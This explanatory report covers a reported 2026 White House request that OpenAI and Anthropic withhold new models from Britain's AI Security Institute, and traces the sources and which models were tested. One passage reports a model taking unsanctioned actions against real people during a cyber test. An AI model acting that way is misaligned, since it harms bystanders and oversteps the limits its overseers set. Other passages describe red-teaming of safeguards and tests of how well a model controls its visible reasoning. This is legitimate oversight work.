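# The White House request to keep new OpenAI and Anthropic models from Britain's AI Security Institute, September 2026

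## How did Britain come to test American AI models before release?

In September 2026 the White House asked the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new AI models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, until the US government had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

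By September 2026, British officials had been testing new American models before release for more than two years. They could do this because Britain had built a well-funded team of testers early and the companies chose to work with it, although no law required them to.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In pre-release testing, an outside body tests a model before the developer makes it available to customers. Official documents usually call this pre-deployment testing. Developers may release a model only to vetted people and organisations, an arrangement known as trusted access. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, this way (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

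Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks, such as an attack on a computer network. A tester may want to study a model first without its safeguards, to learn what it can do, and then with them, to learn how easily a determined user can get around them. The developer reports a model's capabilities, risks and tests in a document called a system card, which it publishes with the model. Any testing by AISI or another outside body would most likely be mentioned there.

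### The Bletchley summit

Britain launched AISI, originally named the AI Safety Institute, as its contribution to the AI Safety Summit that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Sunak wanted a public tester because, he argued, nobody outside the AI companies was checking their models. "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework," he said in a statement that Rappler carried. The institute's first milestone was to have a testing process ready for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

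The summit produced two texts, which press accounts tend to conflate. Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*, for example, presents the Bletchley Declaration as the result of the companies' agreement on testing. The Declaration was a general commitment to cooperate on shared safety standards. Representatives of the European Union and 28 governments, including China's, signed it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). A separate statement the next day addressed testing. It came from the EU, ten countries other than China, and companies including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

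The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) contains the full text of that second statement, and the wording is looser than its reputation suggests. The participants agreed that someone should rigorously assess the risks of new models before and after deployment, and that developers share responsibility for safety with those who deploy and use the models. Governments planned to invest in their own testing capacity, work towards common methods, and share evaluation results with other countries where a developer would deploy the model, if they could do so safely. No company undertakes in the statement to give a model to any government. The closest it comes is a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice together.

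In its summary of the summit as chair, the UK government described the result in stronger terms, writing that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, including through partnerships with safety institutes. Its press release at the close of the summit was more modest, describing a plan for tests before and after deployment with "a role for governments" in them. Taylor Wessing understood that the companies had agreed to let regulators review their products before putting them on the market, but called the agreement non-binding, which a reader of the chair's summary alone could easily miss.

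In the testing statement, governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring outside evaluations of "frontier AI models developed within their countries", in line with their own legal frameworks and in collaboration with other governments "as appropriate". OpenAI and Anthropic develop their models in the United States, so on a plain reading the American government had primary responsibility for arranging their testing, with Britain as a collaborator. But the participants added that this did not reduce the responsibility of governments in countries where people use the models to protect their own citizens. A British minister could cite that reservation to justify testing American models, but it gives Britain no right to receive them, and the statement contains nothing on whether the home government should test first.

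### AISI in 2026

The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *UK AI Safety Institute*. The initials and much of the programme stayed the same. AISI still studies how far AI systems can assist with cyber attacks and how well safeguards hold up, which fit the new name well enough. It also works on concerns of the old institute: alignment (whether AI systems behave as their makers intend), how people could keep control of a misaligned system, and whether models could carry out AI research or copy themselves without human help.

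The AI Security Institute is large for a government research unit. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to part of a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. Older figures in Longterm Wiki, about 30 technical staff and £50 million a year, give some idea of its growth. Stan reports that Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. After the dispute, on 24 October 2026, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement gives no period for that sum, so it cannot be compared directly with the annual £66 million.

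Many of the staff came from the companies whose models they test, or from intelligence work. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete was director by September. Jade Leung, who once led the governance team at OpenAI, was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. On 23 September, the day before Politico's story, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would leave both full-time posts at the end of the month for personal reasons and become AISI's vice-chair.

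When the White House made its request, AISI had been for about two months part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The government announced the move on 22 July 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), along with its plan to divide the functions of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology among other departments. AISI's page on the government's main website now places it in the Cabinet Office, which also supplied the official comment on AISI in Jones's September 2026 article. Jones still uses the outdated description of AISI as a directorate of the science department. AISI's own website had the same description at the end of November, in the footer beneath *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026).

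AISI is a research organisation and does not license models or block their release. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, a feature for The House magazine, Taylor (2026) described it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. Part of the difficulty is that AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests, so it has reason to be careful about how it treats them.

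### Why companies hand over their models

Developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily. No British law requires a company to submit a model for testing before or after release. Proposals for such a law are part of the later debate about British independence.

Testing a model before release lets AISI warn ministers and allied governments about a new capability before customers, including criminals, can use it. Unlike buying an ordinary subscription on release day, working with the developer also gives AISI what it calls "privileged access" to how the company builds its models, and a chance to influence safety decisions while the company can still change them.

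The company gets skilled testers who attack its product and report what they find privately. The law firm Burges Salmon has described how this worked with OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that acts on a user's behalf. OpenAI gave AISI access that customers don't have, including model variants built to be helpful without refusing, the reasoning of the automated monitor that watches for dangerous requests, and live signals from the classifiers, the programs that flag suspect inputs and outputs. AISI attacked the safeguards in repeated rounds and found more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI repaired its products and retrained its classifiers in response. Testers probably couldn't have worked this way without the company's cooperation, which suggests that a legal right to receive a model would replace only part of what AISI gets by consent.

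Testing presumably helps a company's reputation too, because the company can support its safety claims with a government institute's tests. In 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, welcomed such testing as "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", in a post quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

The British government has put some of these relationships in writing. In the technical information section of the *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*, the two sides agree to work together to understand what models can do and what security risks they carry. This "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI through a new programme for sharing technical information, joint safety research and work on safeguards. The section contains no promise to supply any particular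 model and sets no date or stage of development by which AISI should have one. The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements".

Those last words leave open the possibility that OpenAI and AISI also have contracts, on confidentiality for example, but don't establish that any exist or that one guarantees early access. The government signed a separate memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025. Anthropic's practice of early testing is better documented than the terms that govern it. Clark wrote in 2024 that the company had worked with the British institute to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it that June.

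Either side can end an arrangement of this kind. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September 2026 without giving it to AISI first, the Cabinet Office told reporters that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". It did not complain that Anthropic had broken an agreement, and it would have had little basis to do so under the published terms.

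### The American institute and the agreements between governments

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, following an executive order on AI and in the same month as the Bletchley summit. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the institute changed significantly at the start of Trump's term, and people expected it to shift from making AI safe to speeding it up.

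CAISI changed direction only partly. It continued to test models, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely. It later signed or renegotiated agreements with the main American developers that allow it to evaluate models before release. Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names within one year but continued the work that had brought them together.

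Their partnership rests on a memorandum of understanding that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, and Michelle Donelan, then British technology secretary, signed on 1 April 2024. The U.S. Commerce Department presented it as a way of following through on the Bletchley commitments. The British government published a note on its main elements, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024). In the note, the two institutes set out that they "intend to":

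- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical research into AI safety
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information across the breadth of their activities, subject to national laws, regulations and contracts

Donelan described the joint activities in similar words in her 16 April statement to the UK Parliament (2024). The verb throughout is "intend", which governments usually use to record a plan without creating an obligation.

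The joint test was to be on a publicly accessible model, meaning one that people outside the company could already use. The note therefore commits neither institute to a joint test before release, the kind at issue in 2026. The promise to share information is broad but subject to contracts, so a company that gave a model to one institute under a confidentiality agreement could presumably limit what that institute passed to the other. Sharing information about a model also doesn't require sharing the model itself. Washington could have sent London its test results and still asked a developer to withhold the model from Britain without departing from the note.

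In September 2025, during Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a wider memorandum covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. It continued the institutes' partnership on AI testing under their new names, with plans to work on measurement and standards, better understand what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. This memorandum is also a statement of intentions and is not legally binding.

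The 2025 memorandum has no rule on who tests first. Nothing in the published summary of the 2024 agreement suggests one either, though the full text could contain one. In practice the timing depended on each developer. When the American institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic later in 2024, it planned to work with the British institute on the safety feedback it gave them. By then, Anthropic had already let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

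## What did the White House ask for, and how is it known?

According to Politico, the request to hold new models back from AISI came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House's cybersecurity policy office. Politico relied on two anonymous sources, and the British official who confirmed its report to Bloomberg was also anonymous. None of the press accounts quotes a letter or other document, or includes an on-the-record description of the request from the White House. There is good evidence that the request was made, but little for many of its details.

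### The reports of 24 and 25 September

Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge first reported the request in Politico on 24 September 2026. They cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official, according to the Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

The official also told Politico that the White House wanted the United States to review new models first "because they're American companies", a reason Stan quotes. The official added that Washington had followed the same policy with "every new frontier model". Politico is unlikely to have got the basic facts wrong, because the official was defending the policy and had less reason to exaggerate it than someone leaking it to stop it. But the official spoke anonymously, and the White House did not reply to Politico. Anthropic declined to comment.

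Reuters reported the story the next day, attributing it to Politico, but did not independently confirm it. The White House, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters. Newspapers around the world print Reuters stories, so a reader could easily have seen this one in several places and mistaken the repeats for independent confirmation.

According to Stan, a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg on Friday 25 September, while OpenAI declined to comment and the White House again did not reply. Stan doesn't say which parts of the report the official confirmed or how the official knew. People in the British government would know first-hand whether a model had reached AISI. But the request passed between the White House and two American companies, so the official probably learned of it second-hand, perhaps from one of the companies or from Washington.

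Two British outlets covered the story the same day without adding a source on the request. *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026), in the London business newspaper City AM, gave much the same account. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) appeared on the technology site ITPro, which asked both companies for confirmation but received no answer before publication.

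Anthropic had already provided some indirect support. When it announced Mythos 5.1 in early September, it described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Koopman quotes the passage about partners straight after the news of the request, which makes it look like a reply to Politico, but Stan traces it to the announcement, which Anthropic wrote weeks before the story appeared. The passage is good evidence that the government had a part in deciding who could use Mythos 5.1. However, the lines that Stan and Koopman quote do not mention AISI or any request about it.

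### The terms of the request

Politico reported that the White House asked the companies not to share new models with Britain until American officials had tested them. This is milder than asking them never to share the models, but a long enough review would have much the same effect on testers who need a model before its release.

In October, The Straits Times carried a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's story about the reversal, which described a request not to share new models with AISI "before release". That would have ruled out any sharing before release, whereas the September version allowed it if the American testers finished in time. Reuters was compressing another newspaper's story into a sentence, so the difference is probably loose wording and not evidence of a stricter request.

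The stated aim was to make sure that "US systems" were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. "US systems" could mean the AI models themselves, which a foreign government or a criminal might steal, but more likely it means American computer networks. A model that is good at hacking can find weaknesses in these networks, and officials who test it first have a chance to fix those weaknesses before more people get the model. *СМИ* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, supports this reading by giving the purpose as domestic cybersecurity. The reading also suits the office that made the request.

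Accounts differ on how the companies responded. According to Stan's paraphrase, Politico reported that Anthropic "appears" to have agreed so far. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, cites Politico for the broader claim that the companies did not object. Stan's and Koopman's accounts don't support that claim for OpenAI.

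| Claim | Source | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI | Politico, from two anonymous sources | A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Stan |
| The request came from ONCD | Politico | No separate source for this detail |
| The hold would last until the US government had tested the models | Politico | Only the British official's general confirmation |
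| The aim was to secure US systems first | A senior administration official, speaking to Politico | None on the record |
| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 | Press reports from early September onwards | AISI's director acknowledged it, according to Koopman |
| Anthropic held Mythos 5.1 back because of the request | Politico, as an appearance | None; Anthropic declined to comment |
| OpenAI accepted the request | Kommersant, citing Politico | None; OpenAI declined to comment |

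### What the reports leave open

No outlet gives the date of the request. Kommersant places the decision in late September and writes that Anthropic limited AISI's access to Mythos 5.1 afterwards. That order must be wrong, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 early that month without giving it to AISI. Either the White House made its request some weeks before Politico learned of it, or Anthropic held the model back for another reason. The official's remark about "every new frontier model" makes an earlier date more likely. If the White House had been making the same request for each new model, there may be no single date.

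It is also unknown how ONCD made the request. "Asked" could describe a letter, a telephone call or a comment in a meeting about something else. A written request would probably settle several other open questions, such as which models it covered and whether the White House cited any legal authority.

Most of the coverage refers only to "new models", but Kelly links the request to the models that the companies launched on 22 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The headline material on Kelly's article also describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Kelly's link to these models is doubtful because they launched two days before Politico's story. A request to keep them out of British pre-release testing would have to predate the launch, and Kelly cites no source for an earlier date. It seems more likely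 that Kelly read a general report about new models and connected it with the newest ones on the market.

No one has reported how long a US review would last or which agency would carry it out. CAISI is the obvious candidate because it has testing agreements with the main American developers. But Politico's phrase, as others relay it, was "the US government", which could include the intelligence agencies or ONCD itself. The answer may be in a voluntary framework for testing frontier models that the White House finalised in August. The White House had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check whether it had any rules on foreign testers. None of the accounts of Politico's story connects the request to that framework.

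The request may have gone to more than two companies. The strongest hint is in an article on the start-up news site Pathfounders. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites the Telegraph as reporting that Washington had restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Access to Google DeepMind's models had therefore presumably been interrupted too, though the Telegraph may simply have listed the developers that AISI usually works with. Kommersant writes of the largest technology companies "including" OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters of developers "such as" the two, but journalists often use these phrases to avoid committing to a complete list. None of the September reports names Google, and only OpenAI and Anthropic are confirmed recipients so far.

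### Asked, told, ordered or banned?

The outlets describe the same event with verbs of very different strength. Politico wrote "asked", judging by RIA Novosti's translation of a sentence from its story. Reuters used "asked" in September and "requested" in October. Vedomosti's *Белый дом попросил OpenAI и Anthropic не передавать новые модели ИИ Лондону* (2026) also uses "asked" ("попросил").

The headline of Koopman's article uses "tells", but Koopman wrote "asked" and "request" in the text. The address of Bloomberg's web page also contains "tells", with Trump as its subject. Headline writers tend to prefer short verbs and well-known names, and none of the September accounts describes Trump as taking part in person.

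The strongest wording comes from writers who had no evidence for it beyond the reports in Politico and the Telegraph. RIA Novosti used "banned" in its headline and "demanded" in its first sentence, directly above a Politico quotation that used "asked". It added that, in Washington's view, American companies were obliged to give their own government priority. But the official Politico quoted spoke of a "policy" and, in the words Stan reproduces, did not mention an obligation. Kommersant uses both "request" and "demand" within a few lines. Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, called the measure a "ban", and left out the condition that sharing could resume after an American test.

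"Asked" is the best-supported verb for what the White House did. It is closest to the original sources, and no outlet reports that the White House cited a law, issued a directive or threatened a penalty. The word "banned" alone would wrongly suggest that the companies had no choice and that Britain would never get the models.

Still, a request from the White House carries more weight than one from a customer, as both companies had recently experienced. In June, ONCD and the White House's science office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributed the news to a single source familiar with the matter. It called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. By July, Constantin's *The White House is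 now deciding who gets access* (2026) described the administration as "dictating" which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Earlier in the year, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stan. That was an order, whatever the legal force of the September request. A company that had recently received an order might well comply with a polite request in order to avoid another.

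Reuters wrote in The Straits Times in October that developers could now give Britain early access "without running afoul of" the Trump administration. The phrase implies that a company that ignored the request would have risked the administration's displeasure, but no outlet reported what the administration would have done if a company had refused.

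## Which models did Britain test, and which were held back?

Claude Mythos 5.1 is the only model Anthropic or OpenAI released between June and September 2026 for which there is good evidence that AISI did no testing before release. AISI had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, before Anthropic launched it in June. It also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, which came out two days after Mythos 5.1. The public evidence doesn't settle whether AISI had early access to the three models the companies launched on 22 September.

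The evidence is stronger for some models than for others. Anthropic said in a statement reported by Quartz (2026) that AISI had tested Mythos 5 before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's results on Astra. The Financial Times reported the news about Mythos 5.1, and other outlets repeated it, including ITPro in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

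| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI access before release | US government testing before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes | Yes | Anthropic, as reported by Quartz |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Unclear | Unclear | None found on testing by either government |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to selected US organisations | No | Unclear | Financial Times, as retold by Kelly and Jones |
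| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September, in stages | Yes | None mentioned in the system card | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Unclear; "won't be granted", according to Kelly | Unclear | Kelly |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear; "won't be granted", according to Kelly | None mentioned in the system card | Kelly; OpenAI |

### Claude Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two versions of the same model. In the system card for both, Anthropic described Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted, only to a small number of trusted partners. The first were members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to secure their software. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level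 model for general use* (2026), Anthropic planned to deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government.

The US government was therefore involved in the release of Mythos 5 from the start, and AISI still tested the model. Anthropic said that before the launch, the US government, AISI and other outside organisations had spent thousands of hours red-teaming the two models (deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses). That total covers all the testers, so it doesn't show how much of the work AISI did or whether the US government had the models first.

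AISI also worked with Mythos 5 after the launch. In July, AISI discovered that the model had taken unsanctioned actions against real people during a cyber test. AISI (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) both describe the incident. The test used a version of the model that was unavailable to ordinary customers and lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

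By July, Mythos 5 was officially available only to Americans. The export control directive, a US Commerce Department order of June, had restricted foreign access to both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Fable 5 went back on sale around the world, but Mythos 5 returned only to "a set of US organizations", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, pointed out that AISI could test the model despite this limit. AISI may have run some of its tests before the directive, since it identified the incident in July but did not necessarily run every test then. Still, neither organisation's account suggests that AISI had to give up the model.

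### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released the next version, again in two forms, on 1 September. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, describes them as the same model "under the hood", with classifiers added to Fable, and calls Fable 5.1 the most capable model available to the public at the time. AISI could presumably have bought access to Fable 5.1 after its release, like any other customer. But it did not have access to Mythos 5.1, which does work that Fable blocks, and could not test that model before release.

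According to Jones, users got access to Mythos 5.1 through two trusted access schemes, one for professionals in defensive cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic said it developed the life sciences scheme in partnership with the US government.

Anthropic said it was working with Washington to widen access "as quickly as possible". It had written almost the same thing about Mythos 5 on 30 June, when it was coordinating with the government to bring in "domestic and international partners". Both times it seems to have meant customers and Glasswing members, so the newer statement is less informative than it looks. AISI was able to work with Mythos 5 while a similar limit applied, so the restriction to US organisations can't by itself explain why AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1.

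The Financial Times reported around 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to AISI before release. Kelly and Jones both describe this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development, along with configurations not offered to the public and internal security information. The researchers had looked for ways around early versions of its safeguards, and Anthropic had changed its defences in response.

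It is less clear whether an American government body tested Mythos 5.1 first. Anthropic described the recipients as "a set of U.S. organizations", all of which it had vetted. Kelly writes that Anthropic kept the model from AISI but gave access to "similar US organizations". That sounds like a reference to CAISI or another tester, but "similar" may mean only that the recipients worked on security. Jones writes that the model went only to "US vetting organisations", where "vetting" may be a slip for "vetted". A US government test is likely enough, given Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI, but neither Kelly's wording nor Jones's is good evidence of one.

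### Reactions to the withholding

People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Anthropic's decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI, according to Ticong. The public response was much milder. In a statement about continued collaboration with Anthropic, the Cabinet Office neither confirmed nor denied the report and did not indicate whether AISI expected to receive the model later.

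IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not explained why it excluded AISI and had not linked the decision to AISI's July findings. Jones contacted Anthropic for comment but printed no reply.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, had acknowledged by 25 September that the institute did not receive Mythos 5.1, according to Koopman. Jones and Ticong, writing on 9 and 10 September, had quoted only the Cabinet Office. Because most of the early coverage retold one Financial Times story, de Zoete's acknowledgement makes the withholding of Mythos 5.1 better established than the White House request itself.

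Commentators read the decision as a sign of where American policy was heading. Kelly reported fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among US developers. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described a worry in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models, and linked it to the Trump administration's refusal to publish its framework for AI security. Jones recalled that the summer export ban had already led to fears that foreigners could lose access to the best models without warning. None of the three reported a White House request, but the arrangement that people in Britain feared was close to the one Politico described about two weeks later, on 24 September.

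### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, which is defined partly by whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Astra would have been an obvious choice if Washington had wanted to keep one new model from foreign testers to protect American networks.

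AISI tested it before release anyway. The system card OpenAI published on launch day includes AISI's results on alignment and monitorability (how easily people or programs can tell from a model's reasoning and actions that it is misbehaving). OpenAI's log of later changes to the card has no entry for adding them, so AISI must have done the work before 3 September.

For the alignment tests, AISI built a new simulation of difficult cybersecurity exercises in which the model seems to have been given internet access by accident. The model had no real network access, and other AI models simulated the tools and websites. AISI also used an older set of tests in which a model helps with safety research inside a simulated AI company. It ran four shorter tests of monitorability, including one that measured how well Astra could control the content of its written reasoning.

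AISI had more access to Astra for this work than a customer would. It examined Astra's raw reasoning, which OpenAI says is not available in full through its external interfaces. It also measured how well Astra solves mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning, apparently in a mode that OpenAI has no current plans to sell. But AISI warned that the short testing period had limited the depth of its analysis, and it did not complete its tests of how easily people could monitor Astra when the model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks with tools.

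There are also gaps in what OpenAI published. The card's section on outside tests of Astra's cyber capabilities covers Irregular, a private security lab. For attempts to break the safeguards, OpenAI lists SecureBio, a non-profit that tested the biological safeguards, and four private red-teaming organisations that it doesn't name. AISI is in neither list, although it had attacked GPT-5's safeguards in repeated rounds a year earlier. AISI may have done such work on Astra without OpenAI publishing it, and it had cyber tests in mind, since the card mentions monitoring that AISI "intends to use during cyber evaluations". AISI certainly had early access to Astra, but the published results concern the model's behaviour more than its usefulness to an attacker.

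The card doesn't mention a US government test. This is only weak evidence that none took place, because CAISI has an agreement with OpenAI and could have reported privately. The published record therefore doesn't show whether American testers had Astra before AISI did.

No source identifies an OpenAI model that the company kept from AISI before September. AISI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, so it had tested Sol too, though OpenAI doesn't say whether AISI did so before Sol's release. On 9 September IBTimes UK reported that AISI was still receiving models from companies other than Anthropic before launch. OpenAI later refused to comment on the White House request, so what it agreed to do with its next models remains unclear.

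### Was the White House request the reason?

Politico's story is the only source that links the missing Mythos 5.1 test to the White House, and only tentatively. The Financial Times had published its report about two weeks earlier, and neither Jones nor Ticong mentions a White House request when summarizing it. Ticong ends by asking why Mythos 5.1 was different from Mythos 5.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations. Ticong reports that it did so in August, after AISI's July incident, while it tightened containment and monitoring. The pause might well have covered AISI, since Mythos 5.1 is a model for cybersecurity work and the incident happened in an AISI test, but Anthropic has not said that it did. The pause also seems too narrow to be the full explanation, because it applied only to some cyber tests. AISI could have run the kind of simulated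 and written tests on Mythos 5.1 that it was running on Astra at about the same time.

OpenAI gave AISI Astra, a model with Critical cyber capability. This is the main difficulty for the view that the White House had already asked both companies, by the end of August, to hold back their new models. American testers may have finished with Astra in time, in which case OpenAI would have respected the request. The White House may also have approached Anthropic first, or cared more about a model with its safeguards lifted than about one OpenAI planned to sell to the public with safeguards in place. No outlet has reported which of these is true.

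The White House request still seems the likelier cause. Anthropic was openly coordinating access to Mythos 5.1 with the US government, and a senior official later said the policy was for the US to review every new frontier model first. This evidence is circumstantial, though. Anthropic could settle the question, but it declined to comment when Politico asked.

### The models of 22 September

According to Kelly's second article, on 25 September, Anthropic also held back Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI held back GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Other coverage of the request names only Mythos 5.1 as a model that AISI did not receive.

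Kelly's article is also inconsistent. Its headline says the companies "could withhold" new models, but its first sentence says AISI "won't be granted access". All three models were already on sale, so a US-first review could only have affected any special access AISI might want after launch, such as access to versions without safeguards.

On 22 September OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the system card. It contains no results from AISI or any other outside tester, including Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and the security firm Gray Swan, all of which tested Astra. The lack of AISI results therefore gives Kelly less support than it first seems to, because a request aimed at British testers would not explain why the American ones are missing too.

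A better explanation may be that OpenAI saw little reason to send Sol or Luna to outsiders, or to publish what they found. It presented Sol as a cheaper alternative to Astra and Luna as its fastest and most economical model. It rated both below the Critical level in cybersecurity and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. In its internal test of exploiting recently disclosed software flaws, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, Sol at most 5.5% and Luna never. OpenAI also skipped one round of its own biological testing for Luna because the model had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on the easier round.

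None of this proves that AISI had Sol and Luna before launch. There is even less evidence about Opus 5.5, because Kelly offers none beyond Politico's general report. The White House also may not have counted all three as "frontier" models, the term used by the official who spoke to Politico. OpenAI itself rated Sol and Luna clearly below a model that AISI had already tested.

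## What power did Washington have over who sees a new American model?

OpenAI and Anthropic could lawfully have refused the September request, because no American law required them to let the US government test a new model first or to keep it from Britain in the meantime. But Washington had shown in June that it could take a model off the market with a single letter, and refusing would have been risky, particularly for Anthropic.

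By September 2026 the government had six ways of influencing who saw a new model. Only the export control directive had clear legal force.

| Date in 2026 | Instrument | Could a company lawfully refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| By May | CAISI's new and renegotiated testing agreements | Apparently; no duty to submit a model has been reported |
| 2 June | Executive order on sharing models before release | Yes |
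| 12 June | Export control directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No, unless a court overturned it |
| June | Request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Yes |
| July | Gold Eagle and the reported approval of partner lists | Yes, according to the White House; anonymous sources describe approval as required |
| August | Unpublished framework for reviewing closed models | Yes |

### CAISI's testing agreements

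By 5 May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios reported that the agreements cover tests before and after release, and related research. A spokesperson called the OpenAI and Anthropic documents "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), which are usually non-binding.

Nothing in that account suggests that a developer must submit every model, wait for CAISI to finish, or keep the model from other testers. In practice, the agreements did not prevent early British testing. AISI tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June, a month after CAISI announced the new terms.

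According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the labs also saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". At the time, the White House's cyber office was drafting a framework under which the Pentagon would test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. That would have given Washington influence as a customer but no general power over releases.

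### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, after his administration had argued for weeks about how strict it should be. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* relayed early reports that the government might demand models 90 days before release. Trump then postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order he signed was voluntary and cut the period to a maximum of 30 days.

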